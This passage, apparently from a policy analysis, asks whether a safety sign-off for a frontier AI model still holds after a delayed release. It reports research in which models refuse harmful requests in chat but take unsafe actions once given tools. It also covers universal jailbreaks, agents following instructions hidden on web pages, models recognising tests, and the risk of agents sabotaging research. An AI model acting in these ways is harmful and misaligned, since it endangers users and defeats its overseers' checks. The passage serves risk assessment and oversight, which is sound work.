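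Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that rewriting a model's scaffold, the software around it, can keep improving a model with frozen weights until it reaches a ceiling. In their example, a coding agent writes a script for isolating tests and reuses it to check repairs it couldn't check before. They propose an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds such aids one at a time, but they haven't run it. Until someone does, a developer can't assume that a frozen model is already at its ceiling.

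### New tools and permissions

Giving a model tools lets it send money or change a record itself, whereas a chatbot that gives a bad answer needs a person to act on it. Permissions matter as much as tools, since a model that can read a patient's file can leak it, and one that can edit the file can also alter a prescription. Access given by accident also matters, as it did in the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July.

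Tools can also weaken refusals. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They put each harmful request to a model in three matched versions: as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools and extra pressure to comply. Fixed rules then checked whether the model had taken a forbidden action, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required authorisation. They calculated

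divergence = harmful requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe action with tools ÷ all harmful requests refused in chat

Without the extra pressure, divergence ranged from 10 percent for Command R 7B to 52 percent for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model rarely used its tools, and every time it used them on a harmful request, the action was unsafe.

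These were five fairly small models that anyone can download, and even in chat they refused only 44 to 76 percent of harmful requests. The best commercial models may do better. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording differed as well as the setting. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same pattern on three sets of safety tests for models that handle images, including commercial ones. It suggests that the original harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the model the request again before its final answer partly restored its refusals.

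According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. The models still held information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to a refusal less reliably. If the developer in the running example connects the model to a browser in June, the refusal rate it measured in March may be wrong even for users who never open a web page.

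Changing a model's instructions can sometimes reduce divergence. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the standing instructions that a model sees before each request, divergence fell from 37 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 25 to 23 percent for Mistral 7B. A developer therefore can't assume that a remedy that works on one model will work on another.

### What attackers learn

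Some people try to defeat a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Finding one can take an expert hours, but once someone publishes it, other people can often copy it in minutes, which makes the same safeguard much easier to defeat.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much an attacker's knowledge matters when the model and safeguards stay fixed. Its testers combined known attack techniques both at random and with an expert's guidance. On the two models that proved vulnerable, they found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks with the expert's guidance. So a safeguard that holds up against unskilled attackers may fail once experts share what they know.

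Safeguards are also getting stronger, at least on some models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, an AISI researcher said that defeating the latest models' safeguards took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. The researcher attributed the progress mainly to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. Yet AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

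The 40-fold improvement compares two different systems, each tested when it was new, so it doesn't show how long one system's safeguards would last against the newer attacks that appear during a delay. To measure that, testers would have to attack the same safeguards again months later, using everything they had learned since, and record how much less time they needed.

Repeating a safety test before a delayed release might show that the model's filters are vulnerable to attacks developed since the first test. On 17 February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a developer had tested its filters in January and released its model in March, the January result would measure only how well the filters resisted attacks known in January. Because the new technique was automated, counting the hours an expert needs to find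 a jailbreak might also overstate how much protection remained.

A delay gives the developer one advantage, because attackers can't practise on the model and learn its particular weaknesses before release. The advantage is smaller if the same filters already protect the company's older models, where attackers can practise getting past them every day.

### Changes in defences

Whether an attack does harm depends on the target as well as the attacker. In an earlier round of AISI's tests, Mythos Preview could complete one simulated network but got stuck in the other. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in. It also warned that its simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because they lack some of the usual security features. The same score can therefore mean more or less harm, depending on how well real networks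 are defended.

While a release is delayed, software patches, which repair flaws, can change the risk the model poses. Suppose the model broke into a system in the March tests through a flaw in a common program, and the program's maker publishes a patch in April. By September, the same attack will fail on every computer whose owner has installed the patch. But the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which raises the risk for everyone who hasn't installed it. How fast the risk falls depends on how quickly thousands of separate IT departments install the patch, which no test of the model measures.

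The patch also fixes only one flaw, and if the model found that flaw by itself, it may be able to find another. If the model instead followed published instructions, the March score probably overstates what it could do in September.

Defences against biological harm can also change. If more DNA suppliers start screening their orders, someone using the model will find it harder to turn its advice into a weapon, but the model's score on a virology test will stay the same.

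### Better tests

AISI used to give models 2.5 million tokens for each cyber task. That was reasonable for older models, which soon got stuck and gained little from a bigger budget. In tests on models released in and before November 2025, AISI found that newer ones could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. For models from the past year, the estimated rate of progress is about 60 percent higher with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Evaluations that used the smaller budget therefore underestimated both what the best models could do and how quickly they were improving.

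The same experiment can reveal either a weak test or a changed environment. To tell which, the developer can ask whether someone could have done the same thing on 1 March. The March test was too weak if attackers could already afford 50 million tokens, but its result was right for March if they could afford them only after prices fell in July. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses mostly reflects a weak test, because OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

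Better methods can also show that a risk was lower than it seemed. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects, extra computation added about 15 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and about 8 when they didn't. A person trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, but someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out for days. A test with instant feedback could therefore exaggerate how much the model would help with laboratory work.

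### One change, several risks

A single change can lower one risk and raise another. Suppose the developer gives its delayed model access to web search. The model can now find patches released after its training ended, so it is less likely to give a company's security team outdated advice. But it may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page. If the sign-off gives only one overall rating, that rating could stay the same even though the danger has moved from one group of people to another.

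The same pattern can appear when developers change the model itself. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares two versions of xAI's Grok model. The testers found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 but none in the newer Grok 4.5. In every other area they tested, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. An assessment that covered only biological misuse would have shown an improvement and missed the jailbreaks in other areas.

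### The five kinds in the running example

The table gives one invented event of each kind between 1 March and 1 September, except for defences, which have two. What the developer should have done in March depends partly on whether it could have foreseen each event. It could have tested for the events it expected, but it could only make a general allowance for those it could not foresee.

| Event during the delay | Effect on risk | Foreseeable on 1 March? |
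|---|---|---|
| The price of tokens halves by July | Raises cyber risk, with less effect on medical advice | Yes, but not the amount |
| The developer adds a browser and email in June | Raises the risk of harmful actions and may weaken refusals | Yes, if it was already planning them |
| Researchers publish a new jailbreak in May | Raises misuse risk until the developer responds | Only that some new attack was likely |
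| A software maker patches a flaw in April that the model exploited in testing | Lowers cyber risk where people install the patch | Yes, if the developer had reported the flaw |
| A large DNA supplier stops screening orders in June | Raises biological risk | Probably not |
| Testers find in June that the March token budget was too small | Leaves the risk as it was but raises the estimate | Often, from the March results |

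The last row is the easiest to overlook. AISI recommends plotting a model's success rate against its token budget. If the curve was still rising when the testers stopped on 1 March, the developer already knew that the model's score was a minimum. It could have run the test for longer right away, without waiting for anyone's discovery in June.

The developer could also have planned for the browser and email. If its product team was already building them in March, the safety team could have tested the model with early versions. In a large company, the safety team may not know about the plan, so the person signing off should ask what the product will be able to do on release day and in the months after.

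Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer for changes that are likely but whose size is hard to predict. The developer adds protective measures at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous, which leaves room for later improvements. Suppose it considers a 30 percent success rate on a hacking test dangerous and measures 22 percent in March. With a 10-point buffer, it would need stronger safeguards from 20 percent, so they would already be required before cheaper tokens raised the score by 5 points. But a buffer on capability scores wouldn't help with the new jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards, or with the DNA supplier's decision, which makes the same advice more dangerous without making the model better at giving it.

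## When comparable models are already available

While the developer in the running example waits, other companies keep releasing models. By September, a rival's model may give people who want to do harm as much help as the delayed one would. The developer can then argue that its own release makes little difference. This is sometimes true, but it depends on facts about the rival's model that the developer may not know, and the delayed model is no safer than before.

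### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a release is the harm to expect from the model itself, after allowing for its safeguards. The marginal risk is the harm that the release adds, given the models and tools already available:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 100 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each uses the most helpful model they can get. The delayed model would give each attacker a 2 percent chance of success, and older tools give 0.5 percent. In June, a rival releases a model that gives 1.8 percent. The last column of the table adds a fall in token prices, which makes both models more useful to attackers.

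| Expected successful attacks | 1 March | 1 September | 1 September, with cheaper tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| With the release (absolute risk) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Added by the release (marginal risk) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The rival's release cuts the marginal risk from 1.5 to 0.2 and leaves the absolute risk at 2. If tokens also get cheaper, the absolute risk rises to 2.5 while the marginal risk falls again. If a developer reported only the marginal risk, its model would seem safer in September than in March, even though more attacks would succeed.

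Marginal risk also depends on who releases first. If the developer had released in April as planned, its model would have added 1.5 attacks and the rival's would have added none, because attackers would have stayed with the better model. After the delay, the rival's model adds 1.3 and the developer's adds 0.2. The delay may prevent some attacks in April and May, but once both models are out, the total is 2 either way. A developer can lower its own marginal risk just by letting another developer release first.

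### How far new models advance in six months

METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, then over the six months from 1 March to 1 September it grows by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the best new models in March could complete four-hour tasks, the best new models in September could complete tasks of about 11 hours.

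Estimates of the doubling time vary. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 89 days since 2024, which would give a factor of about 4.2 over the same six months. In March, METR lowered its estimates for some recent models by up to 20 percent, so 89 days may be too short. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, which would give a factor of 2.7. From 2019 to 2025, the length doubled about every seven months, and at that rate the factor would be 1.8.

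All these figures are for new models. Between March and September, the delayed model gains only the capabilities that better software or cheaper computation adds. It may have been one of the best models when the developer tested it but be ordinary by the time it is released.

This makes it more likely that a rival offers something comparable, but the developer still has to check whether one does. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so results on them are weak evidence of how much a model could help with biological weapons. The best new models may also have stronger filters, or their developers may offer them only to selected customers, as Anthropic first did with Claude Mythos Preview.

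### The argument from a rival's release

The argument has three steps:

1. A comparable model is already available.
2. People who would use the delayed model to do harm can use the other model instead.
3. The release therefore adds little harm.

Models must be comparable on the capability that matters for the threat. Two models with the same average score may differ a lot in virology or hacking. The tests must also use similar elicitation, or the developer may mistake a difference in software for a difference between models, as many people did when they compared OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. A developer can rarely test a rival's model with its filters off, so it has to rely partly on what the rival publishes.

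The rival's safeguards matter as much as its model's capability. Suppose the rival's filters stop 90 of the 100 attackers, who go back to older tools. The other ten have a 1.8 percent chance of success. Without the developer's release, we would then expect

10 × 0.018 + 90 × 0.005 = 0.63

successful attacks. Releasing the delayed model would raise this to 2, so its marginal risk would be about 1.4 instead of 0.2. A rival with an equally capable model and much better filters hardly lowers the marginal risk at all.

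Whether the rival's model will remain available also matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or improve its filters at any time. For example, a developer that justified a release by citing the biological jailbreaks that work on Grok 4.3 would lose that justification if xAI replaced that model with Grok 4.5, in which testers found none.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep using it whatever its developer decides later, and train away its refusals. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument from the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and an open-weight model fits that description much better than a hosted model, which its owner can withdraw. The comparison is weakest when a developer plans to publish its own weights and points to a rival's hosted model, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published.

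Whether attackers would switch to another model depends on the kind of harm. A determined criminal can usually open an account with another company, but someone who misuses a model on impulse, because it is already part of the software they use at work, may not bother to look for another. And the argument fails for some risks from misaligned models. If a developer's AI agents might sabotage its own research, that risk adds to any risk that a rival's agents will sabotage the rival's research.

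Even if attackers can switch, a second supplier may add more than the table suggests. The table assumes that each attacker uses only one model. With two, an attacker can turn to the other when one refuses, check one model's answers against the other's, or carry on after one company closes their account. Suppose each attacker tries both models and the two attempts are completely independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

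1 − (0.98 × 0.982) ≈ 3.8 percent

We would then expect 3.8 successful attacks with the release and 1.8 without it, so the marginal risk would be about 2, nearly all of the absolute risk. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who is clumsy in the laboratory will probably fail with either model. The true marginal risk in this example is probably between 0.2 and 2.

The release can also lead the rival to cut its prices. Attackers can then afford more computation on the rival's model, so the release contributes to attacks by people who never use the developer's model.

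A developer that argues its release adds little risk because comparable models are available has to apply the same reasoning to benefits. If attackers can easily switch to a rival's model, doctors and programmers can too, so the release also adds little benefit. Comparing a small marginal risk with the model's total benefits would make almost any release look worthwhile.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

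Anthropic has to assess absolute risk in every Risk Report. If it thinks a model poses significant absolute risks, its policy commits it to acknowledging them, even if a rival has released a comparable model and Anthropic's adds relatively little to the total risk from all developers' models.

Anthropic has extra duties when it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

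If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report alone. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also explicitly approve it. This involves people further from the product launch in the decision, but the policy doesn't define what counts as a major role.

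Under the same policy, a competitor's progress could end a delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it held back such a model in April and a rival caught up in June, the commitment to delay would lapse even if the argument for safety were no stronger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

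Competitors' safeguards can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall risk reduction, and to delaying until it can. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release.

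OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, addresses this more directly. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

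Another part of the framework lets OpenAI consider rivals' models without any of these conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release in June could therefore make the group more willing to approve a delayed model in September, without OpenAI announcing any change in its requirements. The formal provision is more transparent, but the ordinary review may have more influence because the group considers the baseline each time it assesses safeguards.

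Both provisions date from April 2025, and OpenAI intends to replace the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity and still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 provisions appear to remain in force.

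### Measuring against a fixed year

Companies can also measure a model against the tools available in a fixed year, so that a rival's release doesn't change the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document about its legal duties, does this for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly suggests comparing a model against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

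In the example, a developer that kept the older tools as its baseline would measure an increase of 1.5 attacks in September, just as it did in March. Keeping that baseline prevents a model from dropping below a threshold merely because other dangerous models have appeared. But the developer needs the marginal figure to know how many attacks another month's delay would prevent.

Under the same framework, OpenAI must record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. If one of those reasons is that a rival's model is available, OpenAI should record the model's name and version and what it will do if the rival withdraws the model.

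### The EU Code's safe reference model

The European Union also lets developers compare models, but it uses the comparison differently. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must determine whether its serious, large-scale risks are acceptable. They can study the capabilities of other models on the market as part of this analysis.

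A signatory to the Code of Practice can skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the reference model must already have been shown to comply with the Code, and the comparison relies partly on benchmark results. A signatory that can show its model meets this standard doesn't need independent outside evaluators. *Overview of the Code of Practice* reports that such a signatory also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

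In a marginal argument, the more harm people can already do with a rival's model, the less the new release adds. But under the Code, a model with unacceptable risks cannot serve as a reference, however many people have it. A developer will also find it hard to prove that its model resembles a rival's, because it knows little about how the rival built and tested its own. In most cases, the obvious reference is one of the developer's earlier models.

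A delay could help a developer qualify. Suppose it releases another, equally capable model in June after a full assessment with outside evaluators. By September, it may be able to show that the delayed model is similarly safe and release it without separate outside tests. This is reasonable if the June assessment is still sound. But if a large DNA supplier then stops screening orders, both models become more dangerous, but the delayed one still counts as "similarly safe". The comparison works only if the developer keeps the reference model's assessment up to date, which the Code requires separately.

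### When every developer cites the others

After both releases in the example, attackers have a 2 percent chance of success with the developer's model and a 1.8 percent chance with the rival's. If the rival withdrew its model, the expected number of successful attacks would stay at 2, because attackers already prefer the developer's model. If only the developer withdrew its model, the number would fall to 1.8. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its model adds almost nothing, even though the two models together have raised the number from 0.5 to 2. With ten equally capable models, each company could calculate its own contribution as zero.

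If regulators or boards accept this reasoning from one company, it is hard for them to reject it from the next. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's provision when it was new. The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer sets a minimum, but the least careful company determines that minimum. If that company weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may weaken its own too, though not as far.

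In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic widened such an exception. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised less at the start and adopts some of the stronger measures only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this to excuse weakening their own commitments, without also becoming more open about risk as Anthropic has.

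Developers also judge their own marginal risk, and they want to release their models. Williams and Freund point out that a promise to pause unless the marginal risk is small gives a company a reason to argue that the risk is small when it isn't. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi makes a related point, "Reality does not grade on a curve," about criticising OpenAI for practices that other companies share.

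Anthropic replies that a careful developer may make the world less safe by stopping alone. If others go on training and releasing models with weak protections, the least careful of them sets the pace of development, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund largely accept the reasoning. They would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep, though they think Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

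The reply is stronger as an argument against stopping all development than against holding back one model for a few months. A company that postpones one release can keep training other models and doing safety research. It may still lose customers and researchers if it waits long enough, so a developer that uses the reply should at least estimate those losses for the particular delay.

In the running example, the rival's June release is a good reason to think that waiting beyond September would prevent few attacks, but it doesn't bring the delayed model back within the limits of the 20 March sign-off. Suppose the company accepted 2 expected attacks in March and cheaper tokens have since raised the number to 2.5. If it now wants to release because 2.4 attacks would be expected even without its model, it needs to make a new decision, openly accepting the higher absolute risk and citing the rival's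 model as a reason.

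## Whether a delay calls for a new assessment

A developer with a postponed model has to decide whether to look again before it knows what it will find. In the running example, the team can't yet say in August whether the 20 March sign-off will hold for a release on 1 September. The argument for checking runs as follows:

1. The sign-off is a judgement that the remaining risk will be acceptable on the day users get the model.
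2. The March evidence supports this judgement only while the assumptions behind it hold.
3. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that something has broken one of them.
4. A check before release could reveal this.
5. So the developer should check before it releases the model.

### Testing the premises

A company's approval of a model depends on the model itself and on its users and defences, which can change before a delayed release. Developers often don't state what date their judgement applies to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. They recommend that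 reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid and why, and that the developer explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

How fast the evidence weakens depends on its kind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most safety cases for AI cover only the point of deployment and rely on tests in which the developer found nothing wrong. In aviation and nuclear power, the safety argument starts with design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. Evidence about design may last longer than test results. If a developer kept dangerous biology papers out of the training data, a new jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned, though a model with web search might still find it. A March test in which the filters stopped every known attack doesn't show whether they would stop one invented in May.

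A longer wait makes a relevant change more likely, almost by definition, but the same is true for models already on sale. If the developer had released its model on 1 April, customers would still be using it on 1 September under the same sign-off, and the new jailbreak would work on it just as well. One reason to treat the delayed model differently is that use produces evidence. After an April release the developer would have had five months of monitoring and incident reports, and it has none for a model that the public has never used. Another reason is that a developer can prevent more harm before release than after it. The developer shouldn't rely on the March tests alone for a released model either, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers keep reviewing a deployment for as long as it lasts.

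A new assessment can also miss the change. If the model recognised the March tests as tests, it will probably recognise them in August. But developers sometimes act on the results. CBS News reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

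The argument that the developer should check because a check could reveal a change works only if the harm the check is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of doing it. The argument also leaves "check" undefined. It could mean spending an afternoon with a list of assumptions or repeating the March tests in full.

### What a full repeat is worth

A simple model makes the comparison easier. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that changes serious enough to make the sign-off wrong arrive at random, at a constant rate of 0.1 a month, or one every ten months on average. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* months is

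1 − exp(−0.1*t*)

Suppose also that a full repeat catches 60 percent of the resulting errors. The avoidable loss is the harm that the developer would prevent by discovering an error before release and acting on it. A repeat then pays if

cost of repeat < 0.6 × chance of a change × avoidable loss

| Months since the tests | Chance of at least one change | A repeat pays if it costs less than this share of the avoidable loss |
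|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 15.6% |
| 6 | 45.1% | 27.1% |
| 12 | 69.9% | 41.9% |

If the avoidable loss in the running example were $10 million, a repeat assessment would be worth up to about $570,000 before the planned April release and up to $2.7 million before the September one.

The answer depends heavily on the rate. At 0.02 changes a month, the limit after six months is 6.8 percent of the avoidable loss, and at 0.3 it is 50.1 percent. Experience in medicine suggests that a developer can easily set the rate too high by counting every piece of news. A systematic review pools all the studies on a treatment, and its authors update it when new trials appear. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, looked at 204 reviews with an updated main analysis. The updates added new trials to 38 percent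 of these reviews and changed the conclusion of only 4 percent. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* gives similar figures from earlier research, 3 to 9 percent.

So even where there were new trials, roughly nine in ten conclusions still held. If the model's rate of 0.1 a month counted all new developments and only one in ten would change the decision, the relevant rate would be 0.01 a month, and the limit after six months would fall from 27.1 to 3.5 percent. The share of developments that would change the decision is probably higher for AI than for medicine, because AI models, unlike heart drugs, face attackers who work to defeat their safeguards.

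The developer also has to count losses to the public. If the public would bear nine-tenths of the harm and the developer counts only its own tenth, it will repeat the tests far too rarely. For the most extreme risks, such as an engineered pandemic, the avoidable loss is so large that almost any repeat would be worthwhile. The limits are then the testers' time and the losses from further delay.

### Screening first

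After a delay, the developer could first have a few people go through the assumptions behind the sign-off and look for events that might have broken them, then repeat the tests only if they find something. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar approach in medicine, which used limited searches to judge which of 24 reviews were likely to need an update.

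To see how screening affects the choice, suppose the avoidable loss is 100 units, a full repeat costs 10 and screening costs 1. Screening detects 80 percent of serious changes and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of cases without them. After any alarm, the developer does a full repeat, which again catches 60 percent of errors. The table shows the expected gain after costs.

| Choice | After one month | After six months |
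|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 |
| Full repeat | −4.3 | +17.1 |
| Screening, then a full repeat if there is an alarm | +1.9 | +16.5 |

After a one-month delay, screening is worth doing but a full repeat is not. After six months, both are far better than doing nothing, and a full repeat is slightly better than screening because screening misses a fifth of the changes. In practice, testers can also use an alarm from the screening to decide where to look. If that raised the share of errors they catch from 60 to 75 percent, screening would be the better option, at 21.9 compared with 17.1 for a full repeat.

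These figures apply only if the screeners actually check for relevant changes. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Screening is especially vulnerable to this because someone can write "nothing relevant has changed" in seconds, and a product team waiting to launch wants that answer. The developer can make this less likely by assigning the screening to someone outside that team and asking for a written reason whenever they conclude that an assumption still holds.

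### Where a constant rate misleads

The model assumes that all changes are unexpected, but the developer knows about some in advance. If the developer plans to add a browser in June, the chance that the AI's tools will have changed by September is close to 100 percent.

Disclosures of failures also tend to come in clusters. At a steady rate of 0.1 a month, three in 15 days, like those from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in July and August 2026, would be extremely unlikely. They came close together partly because Anthropic searched its own records soon after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that hears of one such failure should therefore expect to find others, and shouldn't wait for a scheduled date to reassess its model.

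Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe confidence in a decision with the same kind of curve:

confidence at time *t* ≈ starting confidence × exp(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the rate at which the evidence loses its value. A decision is justified only while confidence stays above a threshold that depends on the stakes. For example, if a company starts out 95 percent confident and requires 80 percent, then with a λ of 0.1 a month its confidence would fall to the threshold in about 1.7 months. If it required 90 percent, that would take only 16 days. Srivastava and Sah call the formula illustrative and warn that real evidence often loses its value suddenly, as when a competing system appears or a regulation changes. They want companies to decide when to renew approvals by measuring how fast the evidence loses value, instead of renewing at fixed intervals. This is sensible for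 a system that a company tests repeatedly, but a developer with one postponed model has no measurements of that rate.

The 45.1 percent is an estimate of how likely a change is when nobody has checked for one. By September, the developer has six months of news, which is more useful than this estimate because it can show whether someone has published a jailbreak or token prices have fallen. The probability model is most useful in March or April, for deciding how much time and money to set aside for a later check.

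### Testers, lost time and worn-out tests

Specialists who reassess a delayed model have less time for a newer and perhaps more dangerous one. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, even though the reviewers ran no tests on the model. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the tester may have to buy another for the next round.

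This is a good reason not to repeat everything after every delay, but a weak reason to skip screening, which the company's own staff can mostly do. When deciding whether to repeat an assessment, the developer should count the other work that testers would give up. If a new model is waiting for the same virologists, a full repeat in the example might cost 30 units instead of 10, and a repeat after six months would no longer be worthwhile.

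Another objection is that checking delays the release further. Users, including security teams that might have repaired flaws with the model, go without it for longer. The developer can avoid most of this by checking during the delay. In the running example, a four-week repeat that starts in early August ends before 1 September and does not postpone the release. If the team only thinks of it on 31 August, it should count the benefits lost in September among the drawbacks of the repeat.

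Requiring new tests after every postponement could reduce safety, because a developer who has doubts shortly before a planned release might release on time to avoid the extra testing. To prevent this, the rule should depend on the age of the evidence. A model released on schedule with six-month-old test results would then need the same check as one released five months late with results of the same age.

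Repeating a test can also make it less informative. Shevlane and colleagues point out that once developers train a model to pass a test, deliberately or because the questions leaked into its training data, a pass no longer indicates low risk. The unchanged model in the running example can't learn from a repeat, since its weights are frozen. But if the developer spent the summer adjusting its filters to block the jailbreaks from the March test, running the same jailbreaks again in August would show little about how the filters handle new ones. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private, and testers could save those for the repeat.

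Finally, a company could go on testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing a test by luck. Its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

Opponents of a release could abuse repeats in the same way. If a safe model has a 5 percent chance of failing each test, it will fail at least one of five tests about 23 percent of the time. To guard against both kinds of abuse, the developer should decide the number of attempts beforehand, report all of them and judge them together. It should set aside an old failure only if it can name something that has changed since, such as a repaired filter, and the new test covers that change.

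### The endless loop and the Elk Creek Dam

If an assessment takes a month, something may change during that month, and the developer would seem to need another assessment, and then another. Medical researchers have a similar problem with literature reviews. According to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*, reviews are often many months or years out of date when they are published, and updating one can take as much effort as writing it. One team that updated a review of pain research in animals after three years had 11,000 new publications to screen.

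The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before going ahead. The Army Corps of Engineers published its first study of a planned dam on Elk Creek, in Oregon, in 1971 and a supplement in December 1980. It approved the dam in February 1982, but Congress didn't provide the money until three and a half years later, in August 1985, when the supplement was more than four years old.

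In October 1985, four Oregon nonprofits sued to stop construction, arguing that two newer documents required a second supplement. One was a memo in which two state biologists warned that the dam would harm salmon downstream. The other was a set of soil maps indicating that the water might be muddier than the Corps had predicted. An appeals court agreed with the nonprofits, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

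The Court accepted that the loop was a real danger. If agencies had to supplement a study whenever new information appeared, decision-making would become "intractable", because each update would be out of date by the time anyone acted on it. But it also rejected the idea that an agency may stop looking once it has approved a project. NEPA exists to keep agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when it is too late. The Court therefore applied a "rule of reason", which depends on how valuable the new information is to the decision still pending. An agency must write a supplement if two conditions hold:

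1. Some major federal action still remains to be taken.
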